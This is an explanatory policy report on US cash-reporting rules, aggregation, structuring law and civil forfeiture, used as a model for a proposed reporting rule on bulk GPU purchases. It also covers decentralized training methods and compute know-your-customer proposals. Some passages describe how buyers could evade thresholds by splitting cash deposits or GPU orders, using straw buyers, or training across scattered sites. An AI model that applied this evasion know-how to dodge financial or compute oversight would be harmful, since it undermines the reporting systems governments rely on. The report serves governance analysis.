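# Bank cash-transaction reporting and structuring as a model for flagging bulk GPU purchases

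## What banks report about cash, and the question for GPU sales

In the United States, banks and certain other businesses must report large cash transactions to the federal government. If a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, the bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) that identifies the customer and the amount. Dividing cash into smaller sums to avoid the report is a crime called structuring.

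Researchers who study AI governance have taken an interest in this system because developers of advanced AI also have to gather something in quantity, in their case computing power. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that companies buy by the thousand to train AI models. A rule modeled on bank reporting would require sellers to report any buyer whose GPU purchases exceeded a set quantity. No country appears to have a general reporting rule for GPU purchases; the nearest rules and proposals concern chip exports. Such a rule might reveal a hidden build-up of computing power, or it might only prompt buyers to split their orders to stay below the threshold, as some bank customers do with cash. Fifty years of bank reporting provide evidence about which outcome is more likely.

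### The Bank Secrecy Act

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 as its first law against money laundering, which means disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate money. The act requires businesses to keep records and file reports that help criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. It did not set a reporting threshold for cash. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The threshold was still $10,000 in June 2026, when the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in a letter that newly proposed rules left it unchanged.

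The letter went to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the act and collects the reports. The filers are "financial institutions", which according to the IRS include banks, securities brokers, casinos, card clubs and money services businesses (such as firms that cash checks or transmit money). The filer verifies the identity of the person at the counter and records anyone that person is acting for. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that federal, state and local agencies can search after signing an agreement with FinCEN. In 2023, nine federal agencies had arrangements to download the data into their own systems. GAO counted roughly 167 million CTRs in the ten fiscal years to 2023.

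The amount alone triggers a CTR. If someone sells a car for $12,000 in cash and deposits the money, the bank files a report even if nobody there suspects anything. The second main report, the suspicious activity report (SAR), depends mainly on suspicion. A bank files one when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction involves illegal funds, has no apparent lawful purpose, or is an attempt to evade the act's requirements. The transaction must also meet a minimum amount, which is $5,000 for a bank or casino and $2,000 for a money services business.

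A customer might deposit $9,000 on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday. Neither day's total passes $10,000, so the bank files no CTR. If the bank has reason to suspect that the customer chose the sums to stay under the threshold, it must file a SAR. A CTR needs no judgment from the bank, so a customer who knows the threshold can plan around it. A SAR is harder to plan around, but it depends on someone noticing a pattern and finding it odd.

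A third form, Form 8300, is the most relevant to shops. Any trade or business must file it after receiving more than $10,000 in cash from one buyer, in a single transaction or in related ones. A computer store that sold $12,000 worth of GPUs for cash would already have to file it, but not if the customer paid by card. A GPU purchase report would depend on what was bought, regardless of how the customer paid.

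### GPUs and how they reach buyers

A GPU does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers developed it to draw images on screens, but its design also suits training AI models, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. During training, a program adjusts billions of values inside the model, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Models trained with more operations have generally been more capable.

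A single chip is far too slow to train a large AI model. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, Meta trained its model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. One H100 would need about 2,400 years to do the work that many chips do in 54 days. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the world's stock of AI computing power at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The largest data centers of the time held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. An order for 1,000 H100s would have been about 1/16,000 of that stock. Only records of buyers could show who held those chips, because a tally of world production doesn't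 identify owners.

Several kinds of company hold those records. A chip designer such as Nvidia pays a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make its chips. Server builders such as Dell and Supermicro then install the GPUs, commonly eight to a machine, with memory and networking. Distributors buy the machines in bulk and supply resellers and retailers, who sell to final buyers such as companies, universities and small cloud providers. The biggest customers often buy directly from the server builder or the designer. Gaming cards, which can also train models, reach ordinary shops through separate card makers, and owners resell them.

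Each seller knows its own customer but often knows little about who that customer sells to. The designer knows roughly how many chips exist but may not know who ends up with them. The retailer knows the final buyer, or at least the name on the invoice, but cannot see what the same buyer ordered from a competitor. A bank is in a similar position when its customer also has accounts at other banks.

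### Training on scattered GPUs

Until recently, small groups of GPUs were nearly useless for training large models, so small purchases mattered little. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that developers have traditionally trained each model in a single massive data center. Several times a second, the chips process a batch of data, make a small improvement to the weights and share that update with all the other chips before starting the next batch. Links inside a data center carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while a home connection uploads at around 60 megabits per second.

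Epoch AI worked out what that difference would do to a model of the size of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving one full update takes

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days,

and training requires about 235,000 updates, which comes to more than 5,000 years. So a developer had to bring the GPUs together, and a building that houses thousands of them draws attention.

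Low-communication training loosens that constraint. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site independently trains its own full copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange only the net changes in their weights, average them, and continue from the result. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts traffic by a factor of 500 and makes the model only slightly worse. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the consequences for governance, cites the same factor and concludes that training over ordinary internet connections may be possible.

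The method performs worse as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolated that factor to about six for 10,000 sites, though nobody has run the experiment.

The largest run of this type appeared in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over the internet, with participants who could join and leave freely. Each site trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then compressed its update by a factor of more than 146 by sending only the largest changes and rounding them coarsely. Together, these methods cut the data exchanged by a factor of roughly 4,400 compared with a full exchange at every step. The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B,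 released in 2023. It scored 67.1% against Llama's 65.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 80.6% against 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The AI research newsletter Import AI wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looked a little old-fashioned in 2026.

The hardware matters more than the scores for a seller's report. The organizers expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, and Import AI counted about 20 participants with eight each. That makes about 160 GPUs, in lots as small as one server.

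Avraham and colleagues moved to still smaller machines in July 2026. Their system splits the model itself, so each machine holds only one section of the layers and passes compressed results to the next. Cards with too little memory for the whole model can therefore take part. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, and a few of the organizers' own trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Participants joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the network processed text at 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data center.

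These runs used far less compute than frontier models. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and the July model about 2.6 × 10²², using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of that time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, still named it as the largest such effort its authors knew of, and noted that nobody had reported how its efficiency compared with training in one data center.

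Epoch AI found that training over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch thinks such training would probably work at frontier scale, but it doubts the trends will hold because of hardware, and it expects no catching up this decade. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project for protein research, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak. A network with the same throughput could carry out about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 and its contemporaries but not the frontier models of late 2025.

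Volunteer projects are an imperfect guide to a secret buyer, though, because they have to recruit people who already own GPUs, while a secret buyer would need money and willing sellers. Such a buyer could also put several hundred GPUs in each of a few warehouses with good connections, which is much easier to engineer than linking thousands of homes. Or the buyer could order from many sellers and ship everything to one address. Splitting the orders hides the purchase, and low-communication training only helps hide the machines afterward.

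### The banking model in cloud computing

Researchers first worked out the comparison with banking in detail for GPUs that companies rent rather than buy. Know-your-customer rules require a bank to verify who its clients are, and who ultimately owns them, before it serves them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same duty for cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. The threshold would be based on total operations and could start at the level of GPT-4, so only a handful of customers would reach it. Above the threshold, the provider would check the customer's identity, directors and owners, and report to the government any customer who matched an official high-risk profile. The scheme borrows from both bank reports by using an amount to decide whom the provider examines and something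 closer to suspicion to decide whom it reports.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include this idea in a plan that would let governments halt very large training runs. Cloud providers would verify large users, record their declared projects and report suspicious activity. To show how hard regulators can press, they cite the $1.3 billion penalty that the Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks. They also want a register that would give every high-performance chip an identifier at the factory and record every change of owner. This would be more demanding than a purchase report because it would follow the chip after the sale. They concede that with millions of portable chips a year, the register would have to run automatically.

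*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also borrows banking's term for evasion, using "compute structuring" to mean dividing a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. Egan and Heim had anticipated this and suggested that providers share information about their customers, but warned that US antitrust law might restrict this between competitors.

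A cloud provider bills by the hour, so it knows how much computing each customer has used, and it can cut a customer off. A GPU seller sees only an order and a delivery address, and the buyer can later move the GPUs, resell them or combine them with others. Egan and Heim drew this contrast for exports, where a chip cannot be called back once it has left, and they preferred to regulate the cloud partly for that reason. A bank is like the cloud provider, since it keeps the account and can watch it for years. A GPU retailer is more like the car dealer who fills in Form 8300 and may never meet the buyer again. But a sales report could cover people who own their hardware, whom a rule for rented computing does not reach unless lawmakers extend it to in-house machines.

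### Two predictions

Supporters of a GPU purchase report can argue that it would reveal buyers who are accumulating GPUs. Frontier training takes so many GPUs that a buyer would have trouble keeping every order small. At eight GPUs per order, the 16,384 used to train Llama 3 405B would take 2,048 orders, each with an invoice, a payment and a delivery that somebody might notice.

The rival prediction is that buyers would learn to split their orders. If the threshold is published, they would know what size of order to avoid, and they could spread purchases across sellers or use straw buyers, who buy in their own names for someone else. At the same eight GPUs per order, a buyer could get enough for a run like Covenant-72B in only about 20 orders. The reports would then give details only about buyers who weren't hiding their purchases.

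Egan and Heim recount that regulators hardly enforced the cash-reporting rule from 1972 to 1985, and many banks ignored it. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, banks began to file far more reports, and their customers began to take more trouble to avoid being reported.

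## How a cash transaction report is triggered

In 1987 the Treasury responded to customers who were splitting their cash by requiring financial institutions to add certain transactions together before comparing them with the $10,000 threshold. This aggregation rule made the report harder to prepare, because a teller who sees one transaction may not know what else the same person did at the bank that day.

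### From the counter to the form

When someone hands a teller $12,000 in cash, the bank must first identify the conductor, who carries out the transaction, and the beneficiary, the person or company on whose behalf it takes place. Someone who deposits cash into his own account is both. When a waiter deposits a restaurant's takings, he is the conductor and the restaurant is the beneficiary. According to the IRS, the bank must verify and record the conductor's name and address before the transaction ends. It must also record the beneficiary's identity, account number and taxpayer number.

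The bank then totals the day's cash deposits and withdrawals separately, and it may not subtract one from the other (FinCEN, 2019). If either total exceeds $10,000, the bank has 15 calendar days to file the CTR electronically with FinCEN. A deposit of exactly $10,000 produces no report. A customer who deposits $12,000 and withdraws $11,000 on the same day appears on a report with both sums, although the account has grown by only $1,000. A customer who deposits $7,000 and withdraws $6,000 doesn't appear on one, because neither total exceeds $10,000.

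The form has 57 fields, by GAO's count. One part lists each involved person's role, name, address, identification number, occupation, account number and amount of cash. Another part divides the cash by type of transaction, such as deposits or loan payments, and another identifies each branch where the transactions took place. The fields for people and for branches can each hold up to 999 entries.

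A report on two cash deposits can need three entries. In one of FinCEN's examples, Tom Doe deposits $6,000 into his own account, and Jane Smith deposits another $5,000 into it later that day. Neither deposited more than $10,000, but Tom's account received $11,000, so the bank files a report. The report has one entry for Tom as the conductor of his own $6,000 deposit and another for him as the beneficiary of Jane's $5,000. Jane has an entry as a conductor, so an investigator who searches for her name will find the deposit even if she has no account at the bank.

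The bank must complete the fields for names, addresses and identification numbers, or tick a box marked "unknown". Other fields, such as gender and industry, are officially optional, but examiners expect banks to fill in whatever they know. FinCEN added these fields because law enforcement agencies said they would be useful in searches. When GAO surveyed the agencies, about 60% rarely or never used the gender field, and about 75% the industry code. By contrast, 94% used account numbers at least occasionally.

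### Which transactions count together

The federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. This covers cash that one person brings in for different accounts and cash that different people bring in for one account. All of the bank's domestic branches count as a single institution.

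A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon has deposited $12,000, so the bank must file a report. The account records will show the total if both deposits go into the same account. But if he puts the money into two friends' accounts, the bank can connect the deposits only by his name, which it needs to have recorded both times.

The rule covers only one business day, so $9,000 deposited on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday are not added together. A customer who deposited $9,000 every business day could deposit about $2.25 million in a year without a single CTR, although the bank would have reason to file a SAR long before then. The rule counts deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday as arriving on the next business day. If the customer left $9,000 in a night-deposit box on Saturday and brought in another $9,000 on Monday, the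 bank would have to report $18,000.

He could also deposit $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day. The total is again $18,000, but neither bank files a report, because each received only $9,000. FinCEN collects reports from both banks, but it can't connect these deposits because neither was reported. A GPU purchase report with the same aggregation rule would have the same gap. The government's database would have no record of orders that each stayed below the threshold at a different seller.

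Banks need to use more judgment when companies share an owner. FinCEN says a bank may conclude that it should add the companies' transactions together if they don't operate separately and independently. An earlier ruling, which FinCEN later supplemented, dealt with a person who owned three incorporated businesses. Each had its own account and taxpayer number, but the owner regularly used money from one to pay the others' expenses. A bank therefore has to look at how the companies handle their money as well as who owns them. If the owner personally deposits more than $10,000 in cash across the companies' accounts in one day, the bank must file a report even if the companies operate independently, because the same person made every deposit.

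### Unknown conductors and oversized reports

Many of the financial institutions GAO interviewed said that adding up transactions by conductor was a key difficulty. A conductor who isn't a customer has no file at the bank, so staff must ask for details on the spot or trace the person later. The bank also has to decide when to start asking. Someone who deposits $4,000 for a friend in the morning may come back with $7,000 for another friend in the afternoon. If the first teller didn't take a name, the bank may never connect the two visits.

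Banks differed in when they recorded who conducted a cash transaction. Some did so for every transaction. One large bank started at $500 because it thought the rule required this, so it often collected information it never needed for a CTR. Three other large banks did not record these details for transactions below $10,000.

A bank can file FinCEN's form without naming the people who conducted the transactions. It can tick a box marked "aggregated transactions" if it identified none of them, every transaction was below the threshold, and at least one took place at a teller's window. If four unidentified people each deposit $3,000 into a restaurant's account, the bank can list only the restaurant on the report.

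The duty to add transactions together depends on what the bank knows, so a bank that asks fewer questions may have to add fewer of them. A GPU seller under a similarly worded rule would have little reason to ask whether a buyer was acting for someone else.

Two banks suggested that FinCEN add up transactions only by beneficiary, not by conductor. That would be simpler, because the beneficiary usually has an account. But a courier who spread cash over many people's accounts in a day would then escape the rule, even if the bank knew who he was.

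Adding transactions together can also produce reports that are too big to be useful. One large bank told GAO that it had CTRs with more than 750 parties and split them by region to fit in all the details. Officials at Customs and Border Protection and at a federal task-force center said that such reports may combine unrelated transactions, making it hard to trace the money. GAO recommended in December 2024 that FinCEN simplify and clarify the aggregation requirements, and FinCEN agreed. As of August 2026, the regulation still had the wording quoted above.

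### Why banks report customers they could exempt

Many CTRs concern businesses that routinely handle a lot of cash. About 60% of the reports filed over ten years included a business. In 1994, Congress told the Treasury to reduce the number of reports through exemptions, and the Treasury introduced two kinds of exemption in 1997 and 1998. The first covers other banks, government bodies, companies listed on the major stock exchanges and some of their subsidiaries. The second covers certain unlisted businesses, and employers that regularly withdraw more than $10,000 to pay their staff in cash. An unlisted business doesn't qualify if more than half its revenue comes from activities such as gaming, money transmission or car sales.

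Only depository institutions, such as banks and credit unions, can grant these exemptions. To exempt an unlisted business, the bank files a one-time form and then checks every year that the customer still qualifies. Large and regional banks generally told GAO that this takes more time, costs more and carries more compliance risk than filing the CTRs. To exempt a gas station that also sells lottery tickets and sends money transfers, for example, the bank has to find out how much of the station's revenue comes from those sidelines and keep checking that the share stays below half. It doesn't have to do this to file a CTR.

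Many smaller institutions said few of their business customers qualified for exemption. The two main US exchanges list about 6,000 companies, while the CTRs filed in fiscal year 2023 identified nearly 11 million business customers. Officials from the Secret Service and two other federal investigative agencies told GAO they would support exempting more low-risk cash businesses.

A GPU purchase reporting rule would need a way to handle cloud companies that buy chips constantly. If sellers had to vouch for those customers every year, many sellers would probably just file the reports, as banks do.

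### Cash payments to a GPU seller

Shops and other businesses file Form 8300 on cash payments above $10,000, and its rule for combining payments covers a longer period than the CTR's. Payments from the same buyer within 24 hours count together, even if they fall on different calendar days. Payments further apart also count together if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that they belong to a connected series. In an IRS example, a client pays a travel agent $8,000 in cash for a trip and two days later pays $3,000 more to bring another person, so the agent must file. The "reason to know" standard is also stricter than the bank rule's "knowledge", since a seller can't excuse itself by overlooking an obvious connection.

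Installments on a single sale count together for a year. If a buyer pays $11,000 in January, the seller files within 15 days and starts a new count. Further payments of $4,000 in February, $5,000 in March and $6,000 in May bring the new count to $15,000, so the seller files again after the May payment.

Under these rules, a computer store must file a report if a buyer pays $9,000 in cash for GPUs at 10 a.m. and returns that afternoon to buy another $9,000 worth. If the buyer returns a week later instead, the store must file only if it has reason to know that the purchases are connected, and the second purchase alone may not be enough to show that.

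The store must also inform the buyer in writing, by January 31 of the following year, that it has reported the payment. It may voluntarily report a suspicious payment of $10,000 or less, but in that case the IRS instructs it not to send the buyer a statement.

These rules apply only if the buyer pays in cash. The IRS defines cash as coins and banknotes and, in some retail sales, cashier's checks, money orders and similar instruments of $10,000 or less. The wider definition covers sales of durable goods that are suitable for personal use and cost more than $10,000. Most gaming cards are too cheap to qualify, and an eight-GPU server is not really suited to personal use. A GPU seller would therefore usually count only coins and notes, unless it knew that the buyer was trying to avoid the form.

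Personal checks, bank transfers and card payments don't count as cash. A car dealer doesn't have to file Form 8300 if a customer pays with $4,000 in notes and a $15,000 wire transfer. A single cashier's check for $12,000 doesn't trigger the form either, because the issuing bank would have had to file a CTR if the customer had bought the check with cash. If a company paid for 10,000 GPUs by bank transfer, the seller wouldn't have to file Form 8300. The company's bank would have a record of the payment, but that record might not show the number of GPUs.

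A 2021 law, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, added digital assets such as bitcoin to the definition of cash for Forms 8300 due after 2023. The IRS (2024) then announced that businesses need not report them until it and the Treasury had issued regulations. In June 2026, the IRS guide to the form still left digital assets out of its definition of cash. FinCEN has withdrawn its own proposals for reporting virtual currency, according to MLex's *Proposed virtual currency reporting rules withdrawn by US FinCEN*. A seller who accepts bitcoin for a rack of GPUs therefore does not appear to have to file Form 8300 for now.

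### Lower thresholds in chosen areas

FinCEN can demand more reports from businesses in a particular area by issuing a geographic targeting order. The agency must have reasonable grounds to conclude that the reports are necessary to carry out the Bank Secrecy Act or to prevent people from evading it. An order can last up to 180 days, and FinCEN can renew it.

The best-known recent example targets drug cartels' money along the border with Mexico. In March 2025, FinCEN ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to file CTRs on cash transactions above $200, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). That September, it raised the threshold to $1,000 to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses", according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. It also added areas, including two Arizona counties named in Greenberg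 Traurig's *Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs* (2025). A renewal in March 2026 kept the threshold at $1,000.

The current order, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), took effect on September 3, 2026 and runs until March 1, 2027. It applies to cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in five Texas counties and three in New Mexico. The previous version also listed parts of Arizona and California, but court orders kept FinCEN from applying it to any of the California businesses. Injunctions still exempt some businesses in Texas.

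These orders lowered the threshold for a single transaction but did not change the aggregation rule. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a customer who cashes a $950 check and exchanges $950 in foreign currency as part of one sale. The business files nothing, because it has to add transactions together only when they total more than $10,000. By the same reasoning, a customer could make ten transactions of $990 in a day, for a total of $9,900, without triggering a CTR. FinCEN encourages businesses to file SARs on customers who evade the $1,000 threshold, but a business can do this only if it notices the evasion. The order also lists the ZIP codes it covers, so a customer can find out where the ordinary $10,000 threshold still applies.

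Targeting orders can cover more than cash. The U.S. Treasury's *Renews Order Requiring Enhanced Reporting When Money is Transferred* describes one that FinCEN renewed in 2026, which requires banks and money transmitters in two Minnesota counties to report extra details about transfers abroad of $3,000 or more. The law also lets FinCEN direct orders at nonfinancial businesses. As the law is worded, FinCEN could require GPU sellers in a particular area to report large payments, including bank transfers, for 180 days at a time. But it would have to tie the order to the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act, such as criminal and tax investigations, and it would have little basis for doing so if a buyer were quietly accumulating GPUs with lawfully earned money.

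## Structuring: splitting cash to stay under the threshold

The aggregation rule covers one bank and one business day, so it misses cash that a customer spreads over several days or banks. US law makes up for this by making it a crime to spread cash deliberately to prevent a CTR. Prosecutors can then punish the customer, but the ban produces no extra CTRs.

Structuring takes two basic forms, according to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005). In the first, a customer makes deposits just under the threshold on several days. In the second, one or more customers make several transactions at one or more branches, on one day or over a longer period, in a way meant to avoid a report.

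### Smurfs and the 1986 ban

In the 1980s, drug traffickers hired teams of couriers, nicknamed smurfs, who went from bank to bank changing cash into cashier's checks for amounts just below the reporting limit. The Los Angeles Times (1985) described seven people convicted that March of laundering $9.1 million through more than 500 bank branches in the Los Angeles area. To stay under the limit, they would have needed at least 910 transactions.

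A customs official in Miami told American RadioWorks that a smurf usually carried $100,000 to $200,000 a day and stopped at 15 to 20 banks. At that rate, one courier would have needed 45 to 91 days to get through $9.1 million, while a team of ten could have finished in less than two weeks. But a larger team costs more and is harder to keep secret. An IRS manual for examiners lists fees, time and the need to involve other people among the drawbacks of splitting transactions. Prosecutors in 1985 hoped to work their way up from the couriers to the major dealers.

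At first, prosecutors had no law aimed at splitting, so they relied on a general ban on concealing facts from the government. One federal appeals court accepted this approach in the case of a defendant who had changed roughly $185,200 into some 21 cashier's checks under various names. Other appeals courts rejected similar charges, some because the law required the bank, not the customer, to report. Congress made structuring a crime in October 1986. *Structuring*, a U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors, gives the laundering of drug money through split transactions as the reason for the new offense.

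Welling (1989), in *Smurfs, Money Laundering and the Federal Criminal Law*, concluded that the harm from money laundering and the drug trade justified the ban on structuring, even though the ban reduced people's privacy.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bans anyone from structuring a transaction, or helping to structure one, "for the purpose of evading" a reporting requirement. It also covers cash payments to shops and other businesses that file Form 8300, as well as FinCEN's targeting orders. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

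Structuring doesn't require any single transaction to exceed the threshold. The regulation's definition, which the compliance site QuickCEN reproduces, covers cash transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days". If someone divides $12,000 among three banks to avoid a CTR, each $4,000 deposit is part of the offense, even though none of the banks had anything to report.

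Splitting cash is a crime only if the purpose is to avoid a report. In 1986, a Senate committee gave the example of a person who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's checks at different banks. This is an offense if he does it to keep the banks from filing CTRs, but not if he has any other reason. Splitting $2,000 into four parts is not an offense either, because the full sum would not have required a report.

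Under the IRS manual, examiners have to show that the person started with enough cash for a single reportable transaction and then broke it up. A shopkeeper who takes in $6,000 a day and deposits it every evening has not split anything. The manual also says that accounting entries alone are not evidence of a violation. Examiners must interview the person, and the manual recommends open questions, such as what the person knows about CTRs and who told him.

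Structuring can be a crime even if the money was earned legally. The IRS has stated that the government may seize structured money whatever its source. A restaurant owner who keeps her deposits below $10,000 to avoid the government's attention can commit the offense even if she earned the money by selling meals and paid tax on it.

### Ratzlaf v. United States

For most of 1994, prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court imposed this requirement in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino offered to take a cashier's check instead, and provided a limousine and an employee to accompany him to nearby banks.

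The banks told Ratzlaf that they also had to report large cash transactions. He bought cashier's checks for $9,500 each from different banks and used them to pay $76,000 of the debt. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more checks. A jury found that he knew of the banks' duty to report and had set out to avoid it.

The Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The law at the time punished only people who were "willfully violating" the ban. The majority reasoned that the word "willfully" would add nothing if intending to avoid the report were enough, so the government had to show that Ratzlaf knew he was breaking the law. The majority also disagreed that splitting cash is obviously wrong. For example, a business owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might keep deposits small for fear that a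 report would attract burglars or reach a former spouse.

The four dissenters replied that anyone who splits cash to avoid a report already knows that the government regulates such transactions. They predicted that proving knowledge of the ban itself would be "difficult or impossible in most cases". In 1988 the Treasury proposed requiring banks to notify customers of the ban, which could have made such knowledge easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal the following year.

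After the decision, the government had to drop many pending cases because agents had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the ban. Courts also applied the decision to older cases, and convicted defendants began to file petitions against their convictions. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offense in September 1994, eight months after the decision. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant knew about the report and structured transactions to prevent it, but not that he knew structuring was a crime.

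### Prosecutions

From 2009 to 2014, the Justice Department prosecuted 787 structuring cases with 1,126 defendants, according to a 2015 Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News. That is about 131 cases a year. Banks filed over 500,000 reports of suspected structuring in the three years to March 2015. Few of these reports can have led to a structuring charge, but the two figures don't give a rate of punishment, because several reports can concern the same person and a report can help investigators prove some other crime.

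Two sons of Jack Warner, a former vice-president of FIFA, pleaded guilty after they and their associates deposited more than $600,000 in New York, Miami and Las Vegas in amounts below the threshold. A former federal agent who used to review CTRs told Reuters that investigators are unlikely to notice one unless they are already looking at the person. He thought that splitting deposits to avoid a CTR attracts more attention than depositing the whole sum and having one filed.

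### Seizures from people with lawful money

Far more owners faced losing their money than these prosecutions suggest. Under civil forfeiture, the government can bring a case against property without charging its owner with a crime. It needs probable cause to seize the money. To keep the money, it must show that a structuring offense more likely than not took place. In the 2012 fiscal year, the IRS seized money or other property this way in 241 investigations where structuring was the main legal ground.

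The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined the practice in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). It randomly sampled 306 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014, then removed five that didn't fit and 23 whose files were sealed or incomplete, leaving 278. In 252 of these (91%), it found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any crime other than structuring and, in some cases, tax offenses. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government took and kept $17.1 million.

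Most of the lawful money belonged to businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, gas stations and shops. In 41 cases the owners had been withdrawing cash rather than depositing it. These owners included jewelers, pawnbrokers and scrap dealers, who said they needed the cash to buy goods.

Agents relied mainly on the pattern of transactions to justify a seizure, and usually interviewed the owner only afterward. In 54 investigations the owner offered a realistic explanation or defense, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it. Some federal prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the money early and then negotiated a settlement. Only one owner in the 252 cases received a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

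Other agencies that helped with an investigation could request up to 80% of the proceeds. They received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in civil structuring cases from 2012 to 2015. This gave them a financial reason to pursue easy cases, though TIGTA did not establish that it influenced their choice of cases.

The 91% figure doesn't show what share of all people who structure cash have lawful money. TIGTA could report only what was in the files, and it thought the transactions in many cases might point to unproven tax avoidance. The sample also covered only seizures based mainly on structuring, so it would have left out drug cases that investigators pursued under other laws.

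In October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures were already falling, and dropped from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in 2015. The Justice Department adopted similar limits in March 2015.

Some owners then asked for their money back. In cases that had gone through the courts, the Justice Department reviewed 256 petitions. It granted 41, returning $1.9 million, and denied the other 215, keeping $22.2 million (Cronan 2018, *Testimony of John P. Cronan*). Cronan, then acting head of the department's Criminal Division, said that some of the unsuccessful petitioners had committed fraud, drug or tax crimes, or had continued to structure cash, but he didn't say how many. A denial was not a finding that the money came from crime, because officials had to presume that each forfeiture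 was valid, and owners who had structured the money themselves could ask only for leniency.

Congress wrote the main restriction into law in July 2019. Under section 1201 of the Taxpayer First Act, the IRS may seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or the owner was concealing another crime. Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* notes that the IRS must also notify the owner within 30 days, and that the owner can get a hearing on whether the seizure was justified. The Institute for Justice (2019), a law firm that had sued over such seizures, described two men who recovered their money only after years of legal proceedings, though prosecutors never charged either with a crime.

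The 2019 law restricts seizures by the IRS. It didn't change the offense, so a person who structures lawfully earned money can still go to prison.

### A ban on splitting GPU orders

Lawmakers who wanted to stop GPU buyers from splitting their orders would probably have to ban it explicitly, as Congress did for cash in 1986. If the law required only sellers to report, a buyer who kept each order below the threshold might not break any rule.

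A GPU buyer's purpose would probably be harder to prove than a bank customer's. Someone with $18,000 in cash can usually deposit it in one visit, so a second visit needs some explanation. A company that buys eight GPUs a month might be waiting for stock, testing the first machines or raising money between orders. Under a test like the one in the IRS manual, investigators would have to show that the company could have placed one large order and broke it up to avoid the report. They might find evidence of this in emails or budgets, but sales records alone would rarely be enough.

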